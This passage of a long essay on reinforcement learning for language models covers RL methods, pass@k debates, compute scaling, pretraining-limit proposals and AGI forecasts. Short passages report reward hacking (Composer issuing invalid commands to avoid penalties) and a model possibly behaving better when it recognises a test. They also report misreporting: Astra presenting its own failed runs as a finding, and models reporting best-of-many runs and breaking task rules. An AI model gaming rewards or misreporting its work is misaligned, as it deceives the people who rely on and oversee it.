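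The added examples made the model better at following instructions but at first much worse at mathematics. DeepSeek attributes this loss to the small number of examples. Later training stages recovered most of the loss, but R1-Zero remained better on the olympiad and science questions. This partly supports Silver and Sutton's view that human examples can limit a system. The examples also helped make R1 far more useful for ordinary requests.

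DeepSeek also tested whether imitation could replace RL. It trained one 32-billion-parameter model with RL and another to imitate answers from the R1 project. The RL-trained model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the imitating model scored 72.6%. A small model therefore doesn't need its own RL to reason well. But the answers it imitated came from a model trained with RL, so the experiment doesn't show that developers could have skipped RL entirely.

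### From exam questions to long tasks

R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines, and DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. R1 fixed 49.2% of the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. Developers have since put much more effort into such tasks.

In a typical software task, the model gets a copy of a project, a bug report and access to a command line. It reads files, edits them and runs programs, often over dozens of steps. Hidden tests determine the reward. In a computer-use task, the model receives screenshots and sends clicks and keystrokes. A script may check the result, for example whether the right meeting has appeared in a calendar.

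Developers of search agents adapted GRPO to such actions. *DeepDiver* (2025) uses it to train a model to search the open web. *CriticSearch* (2025) trains the model only on the reasoning, queries and answers it generated, and excludes the text the search engine returned because the model did not generate it.

Some developers have published enough to show what RL added:

- In July 2025 the Agentica project and Together AI trained the open model Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 software tasks using only RL. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by about 20 percentage points, to 42%.
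- In December 2025 DeepSeek reported on V3.2, which it had trained in more than 1,800 artificial environments. RL on these tasks improved the model's use of unfamiliar tools, whereas RL on only code and search did not.
- In January 2026 Moonshot AI reported that RL on visual tasks had also improved Kimi K2.5's scores on several text-only tests, by about 2 percentage points each.
- In February 2026 Cursor released Composer 1.5, a coding model with the same pretrained base as Composer 1 but 20 times as much RL. Its score on Cursor's own test rose from 38.0% to 44.2%.

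The DeepSeek result resembles the one from XLand, where training on a wide range of tasks made agents more flexible. Both suggest that skill learned from reward carries over best to new tasks when the training tasks are varied.

The largest American companies usually disclose less. In May 2025, OpenAI released codex-1, a version of o3 for programming, and said it had used RL on real coding tasks in a variety of environments. It published the finished model's scores but didn't compare them with the same model's scores before that training. Outsiders can't tell from such announcements how much of an improvement came from RL and how much from better pretraining, better examples or more computation per answer.

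### Graders for work without an automatic check

No program can run a test on a market report or a piece of medical advice, so developers often use another language model as a grader. In one method, developers give the grader a rubric, a list of criteria with points. For advice about chest pain, the rubric might give 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 2 for asking about medication, and deduct 4 for inventing a dose. An answer that tells the user to call an ambulance but invents a dose earns 1 point.

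In 2025, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 using rubrics, with the model grading its own answers. Moonshot also continued training the grader on tasks with automatic checks to keep its judgement accurate. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* describes a method that needs no grader and instead rewards reasoning that raises the probability the model assigns to a reference answer. This works only if someone has written a reference answer.

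*DeepSeek-R1* reports that language-model graders work well for comparing a short answer with a reference, but not for grading long or open-ended writing. Rewards based on real users' reactions can also go wrong. In March 2026, Cursor described updating Composer as often as every five hours using people's reactions to its work. At one point, the training program discarded any attempt that contained an invalid command. Composer learned to issue such commands when it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting these attempts as failures.

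### What happened to the older parts of RL

R1-Zero did without most of the components that earlier RL agents relied on.

| Component | Role in earlier agents | What R1-Zero used instead |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | Estimated the return from each situation | The average reward of a group of answers |
| Exploration | Random moves or bonuses for trying new things | Chance variation in a pretrained model's answers |
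| World model | Predicted the results of actions | Nothing, since adding a token has a known result |
| Options | Multi-step skills with learned endings | Steps of reasoning written in words |
| Search | Looked ahead through possible moves | Longer reasoning within a single answer |

DeepSeek tried a search like AlphaZero's but ran into two problems. A partly written text has vastly more possible continuations than a chess position, and when DeepSeek limited how many the program could examine, the search tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed accurate estimates of how good half-finished answers were, which are hard to learn because a model may later notice and correct a mistake.

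DeepSeek also rejected rewards for individual reasoning steps because it found steps hard to define and even harder to grade. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a model can learn to write steps that merely look correct, and that scoring each step could discourage it from making and then correcting mistakes. The guide suggests that rewards for the final result alone may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing.

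For long tasks, researchers are returning to methods that assign credit to individual steps. An agent that fails after 200 clicks may have made one mistake near the end, and GRPO would discourage all 200 equally. *CriticSearch* uses a second language model to look back over a finished search and judge which steps helped. ByteDance's UI-TARS-2, a computer-use agent from September 2025, was trained with PPO and a value function. World models could also become more important, because an agent that sends emails or orders chemicals can't undo its experiments the way a coding agent can by working in a disposable copy of a project.

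Silver and Sutton complain that language-model developers have "thrown out the baby with the bathwater" by neglecting these ideas. Their objection to rewards based on human judgement is a good criticism of RLHF but applies less well to verifiable rewards, since a program will accept a correct answer even if no person would have thought of the method. Silver and Sutton themselves cite DeepSeek's work as an example of progress through self-generated data.

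Their point about exploration is stronger, because R1-Zero tried only what its pretrained model was already reasonably likely to write. Other methods can encourage more variety. Song and colleagues put a model's earlier attempts and their rewards into its prompt, then alternately told it to try something different and to improve on its best attempt. Its answers improved without any change to its weights. But the model still drew on what it had learned from human text, and researchers disagree about whether RL can take a model much beyond that.

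Silver's objection is partly about the purpose of the research. In a talk reported by Physics World, he said that giving AI existing human knowledge "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. R1-Zero leaves that question open, because RL began only after pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens. But it shows that a simple reward can greatly improve the mathematics of a model that already has such knowledge, without further worked solutions.

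## Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities, and what it costs

RL raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on a mathematics exam from 15.6% to 77.9%. Either the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. If RL only improves reliability, the pretrained model limits what the finished system can do, which makes it hard to argue that RL is the source of general intelligence.

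### Measuring what a model can reach

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose one model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any attempt, while another always solves the same 80% of the problems and never solves the rest.

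| Attempts (k) | Scattershot model | Consistent model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 8 | 34% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 64 | 96% | 80% |

The consistent model solves sixteen times as many problems on a single attempt, but the scattershot model overtakes it at 32 attempts because it has some chance of solving every problem. If RL turned the scattershot model into the consistent one, most users would be very pleased, even though the model could no longer solve a fifth of the problems.

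A high pass@64 is useful only to someone who can pick out the right answer. A programmer can run 64 candidate programs through a set of tests, but a client can't read 64 legal opinions to find the sound one.

### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on six tests that ranged from school arithmetic to competition problems. The RL-trained models scored higher when each model had one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every test. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

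The same thing happened with programming problems and with mathematics questions about images. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. On the AIME exam, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that its RL-trained version could. The choice of algorithm made little difference. After training with each of six RL methods, the models' pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

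Guessing could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning. Six problems is a small sample, but the programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, since a random program almost never passes a full set of tests.

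By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers clearly outperformed its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that a model can learn new patterns of reasoning from a stronger teacher, while RL of the kind they studied mainly makes existing patterns more frequent. But the teacher had also been trained with RL, as in DeepSeek's own imitation experiment.

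### Gains beyond the base model

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reached the opposite conclusion in ProRL, a study published in May 2025. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. To keep the answers varied, they penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy and occasionally replaced that copy with the current model. On some tasks the trained model stayed ahead of the starting model however many attempts each had, and it solved some puzzles that the starting model never did. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model had done worst.

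Longer training can't be the whole explanation, because Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both rises and falls in pass@1024 after only 200 steps. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common outcome, especially in mathematics, was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024, as Yue's team had found. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The choice of training problems also mattered, since adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in Qwen's pass@1024 on a set of programming contests.

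Cheng and colleagues explain these differences by how often a model chooses each strategy it knows. By changing these frequencies, RL can greatly change which problems a model appears able to solve, even if the model neither learns nor loses a strategy. Suppose only one strategy works on a problem, and the model picks it once in 2,000 attempts. Its chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts is 40%. If RL makes the strategy ten times more common, the chance rises to 99%. If RL on other problems makes it ten times rarer, the chance falls to 5%.

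They also had a language model sort the answers to 240 questions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, but 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the RL-trained model's answers used a faster binary search. These results are weak evidence that RL added new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in any of 16 answers.

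*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers stronger evidence. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable during RL. This doesn't prove that they were impossible before, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier problems could lower it. Too much practice on problems that a model can already solve seems to narrow the range of problems it can solve.

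Results from late 2026 haven't ended the dispute. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, and concludes that RL "does not expand" what a model can do. On a 30-question exam, that drop would be a single problem. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) goes further, stating in its subtitle that every pass@1 gain comes with a pass@k loss. That can't be true of every test as a whole, because Qwen gained on both measures in BoxNet, but a gain on one problem may often come with a loss on another. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) argues, more defensibly, that a crossover shows how training has moved probability between problems and doesn't reveal an absolute ceiling.

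### When reliability becomes a new ability

Part of the disagreement is about what "new" means. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that ordinary RL can't produce an output that had no chance of appearing when training began. This rules out almost nothing for a language model, because the model gives every token at least a tiny probability. If an ability counts as new only when the untrained model had no chance of showing it, AlphaZero learned nothing new either, since its untrained network could have played a perfect game by luck.

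A fairer standard is whether the base model would succeed in a realistic number of attempts. By that standard, Yue's team showed that RL on short mathematics and programming problems mostly made models more reliable, and the BoxNet result shows that RL can also enable a model to solve problems it rarely solved before.

The distinction between adding abilities and improving reliability matters less on long tasks. Suppose a task has twenty steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. RL has only made the model more reliable at each step, but the model can now complete a task that it almost never could before. The pass@k studies mostly used problems with one short answer, so they are weak evidence about projects that last for days. Yue's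 team also suggested that longer interaction with an environment might let RL add new abilities.

### How much a pass or a fail can teach

RL's other weakness is how little a model learns from each attempt. In information theory, an outcome with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits, so a coin toss carries 1 bit and a one-in-eight event carries 3. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average information from learning its result is

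H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

At a success rate of 10%, a success provides 3.32 bits of information. A failure provides only 0.15 bits because it is the expected outcome. The average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits per attempt.

| Success rate | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
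| 1% | 6.64 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 | 0.0000014 | 0.00002 |

The average is highest at a success rate of 50%, where it is 1 bit. The formula doesn't include the length of the attempt, so a one-line answer and a week of programming have the same limit if both end in a pass or a fail. A reward with more possible values can carry more information. For example, a score from 0 to 15 has 16 possible values and can carry up to 4 bits.

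The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to long tasks in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In METR's tests, OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half, when allowed about 16 million tokens per task. Ord guessed that an attempt might produce a million tokens of output. Training on such tasks would then provide less than 1 bit of information per million tokens, or roughly a millionth of what pretraining can provide. The exact ratio depends on that guess, but the information per token falls as tasks get longer.

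Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a related objection in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He compared RL based on final results to sucking supervision through a straw. He said this training rewards the wrong turns in a successful attempt along with the good steps, whereas a person would review the work and decide which parts had gone well. He didn't think scoring each step was an easy solution, because models learn to exploit flaws in the language models that do the scoring. In one case he described, the scoring model gave full marks to a solution that ended in nonsense.

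These objections apply less to AlphaZero. As a reader of Dwarkesh Patel's blog pointed out, AlphaGo's network learned to match the results of a search, which can provide hundreds of bits of information per game. The search gives each possible move a score, while the final result is only a win or a loss. DeepSeek tried a similar search with language models but couldn't make it work.

### Why a few bits can be worth a lot

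The number of bits doesn't measure how useful they are, a problem that also applies to LeCun's comparison of feedback. Ten yes-or-no answers can pick out the one treatment that works from 1,024 candidates. Much of the information in pretraining concerns details like the exact wording of web pages, while all of RL's bits concern whether the model achieved the goal its developers chose. Patel has made this point when writing about RL's inefficiency. bogtog, a commenter on Hacker News, added that each result slightly adjusts many small decisions, and that adjustments repeated across many different problems may generalise well. Spreading one bit over a hundred decisions doesn't create more information, but over many attempts the useful decisions should stand out.

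R1-Zero shows that a small amount of information can have a large effect. It generated about 5.3 million answers during RL, so the checks on their correctness supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. Its pretraining data contained 14.8 trillion tokens, which would have supplied almost three million times as much information even at only 1 bit per token.

That comparison also helps explain the pass@k results. Choosing among a thousand strategies that a model already knows takes about 10 bits of information, so RL can do it in relatively few attempts. Teaching a model chemistry or French from passes and fails alone would take vastly more. RL is therefore most efficient when it selects from what the model has already learned through prediction, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to reach human-level AI from reward alone. Ineffable Intelligence would need a much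 richer source of feedback than a score at the end of each attempt.

### What more RL computing buys

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how performance improves as developers spend more on RL. Their experiments took more than 400,000 hours of work by graphics processors (GPU-hours), mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. An S-shaped curve fitted the results:

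R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R is the share of correct answers after RL training with an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the share before that training. A is the ceiling that R approaches, C_mid is the compute needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 61%, and gets halfway between them after 10,000 GPU-hours, with B = 1. It reaches about 47% after 20,000 hours, 53% after 40,000 and 56% after 80,000. Each doubling takes twice as many additional GPU-hours as the last and brings a smaller gain.

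In the largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. Many popular adjustments to the training method changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling but barely moved the ceiling. Others moved it more. For example, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Model size mattered even more, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, which reports that a much larger model matched the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL computing.

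The ceilings suggest that RL can achieve more with a better pretrained model. They apply to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so they don't show that RL in general is near its limit. The predictions may be less dependable outside mathematics. When Cheng and colleagues tested similar curves in 2026, the accuracy of the predictions varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

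Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* is more pessimistic. It uses published results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that letting a model use 100 times as much computing to answer improved performance as much as giving it 10,000 times as much RL. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate rests on little data. It adds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so an expensive improvement may not stay expensive.

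Ord also argues that RL's rapid gains were possible because developers started from a very low base. R1-Zero's RL, for example, took about 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the computing used for its pretraining. Ten times as much RL would have raised the total by about a third. Another tenfold increase would have more than tripled that new total.

Some developers now devote a much larger share of training compute to RL than was used for R1-Zero. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. Cursor spent more on RL for its coding model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the underlying model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). A large RL budget shows that developers expect a lot from RL, but it doesn't show that RL contributes a matching share of the model's ability.

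### Progress with and without better pretraining

There is good evidence that RL has driven a lot of recent progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and RL. The timing could be a coincidence, but OpenAI's models allow a closer comparison because, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. On that account, OpenAI's gains over those 18 months came from training after pretraining.

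In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that support this account for o1 and o3. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before RL, so lower is better. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Each company measures loss on its own data, so losses are comparable only within a company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
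|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. RL alone doesn't account for the whole gain, because o3 also uses far more computing per answer, although RL trained it to use that computing well. Better pretraining also helps. GPT-4.5, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 10 points more than GPT-4o.

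Pretraining has since regained importance. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The rise in capability scores hasn't sped up as much, so the same drop in loss doesn't reliably bring the same gain in ability.

### Kaplan's argument against a limit on pretraining alone

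Kaplan published these figures in reply to a safety proposal. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss. A perplexity of 4 means that a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

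Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, partly because it doesn't measure what RL adds. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan as saying that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Companies could also make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for low loss.

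Kaplan also objects that a limit on improving pretraining would give companies an incentive to rely more on RL. A company could still compete by applying more RL to a smaller, cheaper model. It could even move some ordinary text prediction into the RL stage, where the limit wouldn't count it. Kaplan expects this to be more dangerous because Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, and heavy training can amplify a mistake in any one environment's reward. The study of o3's training by Apollo Research and OpenAI supports part of this concern, since later versions paid more attention to what their grader would reward.

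Anthropic's own evidence is more tentative. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, reports the results of an automated audit of four recent Claude models. The score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pretraining. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Kaplan also accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

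Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share the concern about RL but still favour a limit on pre-training. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit. They therefore consider the proposal incomplete, but think it would still slow progress and could lead to broader rules.

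The effect of a limit on pretraining depends partly on whether RL adds new abilities. If RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, its gains should shrink as a company keeps training the same pretrained model, and the limit would eventually constrain the whole system's progress. If RL can keep extending what a model can do, especially on long tasks, companies could make their models much more capable without improving pretraining at all.

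## Forecasts of human-level AI and the case against early dates

Long before anyone trained a language model with RL, researchers disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive. Between 2011 and 2013, Alexander Kruel emailed researchers a list of questions about AI, including by what years they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no catastrophe halted progress. His standard email, which Gyrodiot reproduces, described the project as an informal interview for a community blog. Kruel wrote to people who were well known, had published relevant papers or turned up in web searches for terms such as "reinforcement learning", and readers suggested others. The answers show how much informed people disagreed, but their average wouldn't represent the whole field.

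### Littman's dates and his reasons

Michael Littman told Kruel that RL is a key technology for human-level AI because it deals with "the algorithms behind motivated behavior". He nevertheless gave late dates, with a 10% chance by 2050, 50% by 2062 and 90% by 2112. When a reader pointed out that these dates put 40% of the probability into 12 years, Littman replied that he had been partly joking and explained where 2050 came from.

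It came from a graph about a different problem, 3-SAT. The task is to find true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, but researchers had found methods that take cⁿ steps, with smaller and smaller values of c. For 100 variables, reducing c from 2 to 1.3 cuts the work from about 10³⁰ steps to about 250 billion. Littman had once plotted c against time and found that the line would drop below 1 around 2050. That would mean P = NP, or roughly that computers can quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

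The line can't really continue below 1, because large problems would then take less time than small ones. Littman said he didn't put much trust in such graphs, so the year 2050 deserves little weight. He gave better reasons for expecting slow progress.

Littman argued that human intelligence consists of many layers of interacting subsystems, most of them hard to get right. He thought that perfecting any one of them would improve the whole only slightly, so the last five years before human-level AI would be "pretty boring". But interacting parts can also produce a sudden improvement at the end. If a task needs ten subsystems and each independently works half the time, the system succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Perfecting five of them raises the success rate to only 3%, but perfecting the last one raises it from 50% to 100%.

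Littman's other reason was that intelligence grows by experimenting with the world. Asked what would happen after human-level AI arrived, he therefore gave such a system almost no chance of making itself vastly superhuman within days and a 1% chance within five years, a period that would at least allow "some experimentation". He thought simulations were excellent for proposing solutions but couldn't replace the real world for evaluating them.

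Littman also didn't think deep networks and RL could reach human-level AI without new ideas about how intelligence works, according to *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), a summary on Jeff Kaufman's blog. He had found deep learning more brittle than he expected, since published results often depended on having many settings in just the right range. In a later email to Kaufman, he called it a mistake to treat intelligence as a physical quantity that more computing power will simply increase. By 2025 he was emphasizing control rather than dates. "Programs are not in charge, they're programs," he said in Amii's *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025).

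### How far the other forecasts differed

Littman answered Kruel's original question about "roughly human-level" intelligence. Most others in the table answered the later version about science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

| Researcher | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Loosemore | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Monica Anderson | 2020 | 2026 | 2034 |
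| J. Storrs Hall | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
| Pei Wang | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Eray Özkural | 2025 | 2030 | 2045 |
| Laurent Orseau | 2017 | 2032 | 2100 |
| Michael Littman | 2050 | 2062 | 2112 |
| Kevin Korb | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 |

Orseau, who works on the theory of general agents, hoped researchers would have built the core of a general AI by 2025. He then allowed 5 to 20 years for engineering and for the system to learn. Özkural also expected training to take longest and guessed that teaching an AI basic science would take ten years and $10 million. Korb, a specialist in probabilistic reasoning, called the assumption of uninterrupted progress unrealistic. John Tromp, who studies the mathematics of Go, gave no dates but expected computers to master only "well-defined and specialized tasks" in his lifetime. He thought science requires too much social interaction and understanding of the real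 world.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was among the optimists. In 2011 he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and he told TIME that he had first made this prediction many years earlier. At the end of 2011 he described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of later dates, with a peak in 2025 and a mean of 2028. If the curve starts in 2011, it gives about a 36% chance of human-level AI by 2025. Someone who held this view and learned only that 2025 had passed without it should have moved the 50% date to about 2030.

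In Google DeepMind's December 2025 podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, Legg still gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 and expected full AGI within a decade. Either he thought progress had been a little better than his original forecast implied, or minimal AGI is an easier target than the one he had in mind in 2011.

### Uther's objection to the question

William Uther, a computer scientist, declined to give dates because he objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity. He told Kruel that computers already played chess better than anyone and could drive roughly as well as people, but that no robot could clean up a child's messy bedroom. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes the related point that researchers dispute what "intelligence" and "generality" mean.

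Suppose five abilities reach human level in 2000, 2015, 2025, 2030 and 2060. A forecaster who requires most of them will say 2025, and one who requires all of them will say 2060, even if they agree on the date for each ability. Uther's objection therefore explains some of the spread in the table, but it doesn't make forecasting pointless. He thought "automated science" was a much clearer target than human-level AI, and Kruel's later question named particular fields and allowed for uneven ability.

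Current systems are clearly uneven. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI was here, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, called a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, "jagged AGI" (recounted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Neither description settles whether a model meets METR's standard, which includes doing complex, months-long projects as well as an expert would.

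### What AI could do by December 2026

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy estimated that agents that could work like human employees were about a decade away. The weaknesses he listed in current agents included poor computer use and an inability to keep learning from what people tell them. Some of these gaps then closed much faster than his estimate suggested.

One example is ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an agent in unfamiliar games without instructions. The agent has to work out the goal and how to reach it, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, while leading AI models scored under 1%. Later that year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%.

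The result depends partly on the test conditions. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, points out that Astra used an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison did not. According to ARC Prize, the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. Even the lowest score is a large improvement in eight months, although ARC Prize cautions that a perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence.

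AI made even more striking progress in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the shapes of spaces, and proved the main result in Lean.

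Models did less well at ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI, such as designing charts and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In one task, Astra set up an experiment with too little room for the tested models to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

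A score of 65% doesn't mean a model has done 65% of the work, because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. An update the following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reported an average of 82% for Fable 5.2, but no model met the employee standard on any task. Epoch had already removed one simpler task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

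### Whether models can do AI research

Much of the current argument about when human-level AI will arrive concerns AI research, because an AI that could do it well might speed up the development of its successors. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. That method, self-distillation policy optimisation, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never been exposed to it, each got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to find something that beat a strong existing method.

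Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training and excluded changes outside the task's rules. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best results. This can make a useless method look good, because if random variation moves scores by about 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Two newer models probably knew the human method from their training data but still couldn't fully match it.

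Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions that had no score to improve. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days for each, $3,000 of model use, and computing for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the agent's work. The agent did all the engineering without help, but both reviewers unambiguously rejected its papers. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half of its model budget. When automated reviews pointed out problems, it mostly added caveats instead of changing its approach.

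Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Still, the result is consistent with *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), in which a coding agent chose its own questions and produced five papers. AI reviewers considered some of them suitable for a workshop but rated their novelty low.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a much more favourable result from testing a narrower skill, choosing and interpreting experiments. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model described experiments and a separate coding agent carried them out. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same coding agent, and the researchers compared the model with the best human attempt. If that attempt needs 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

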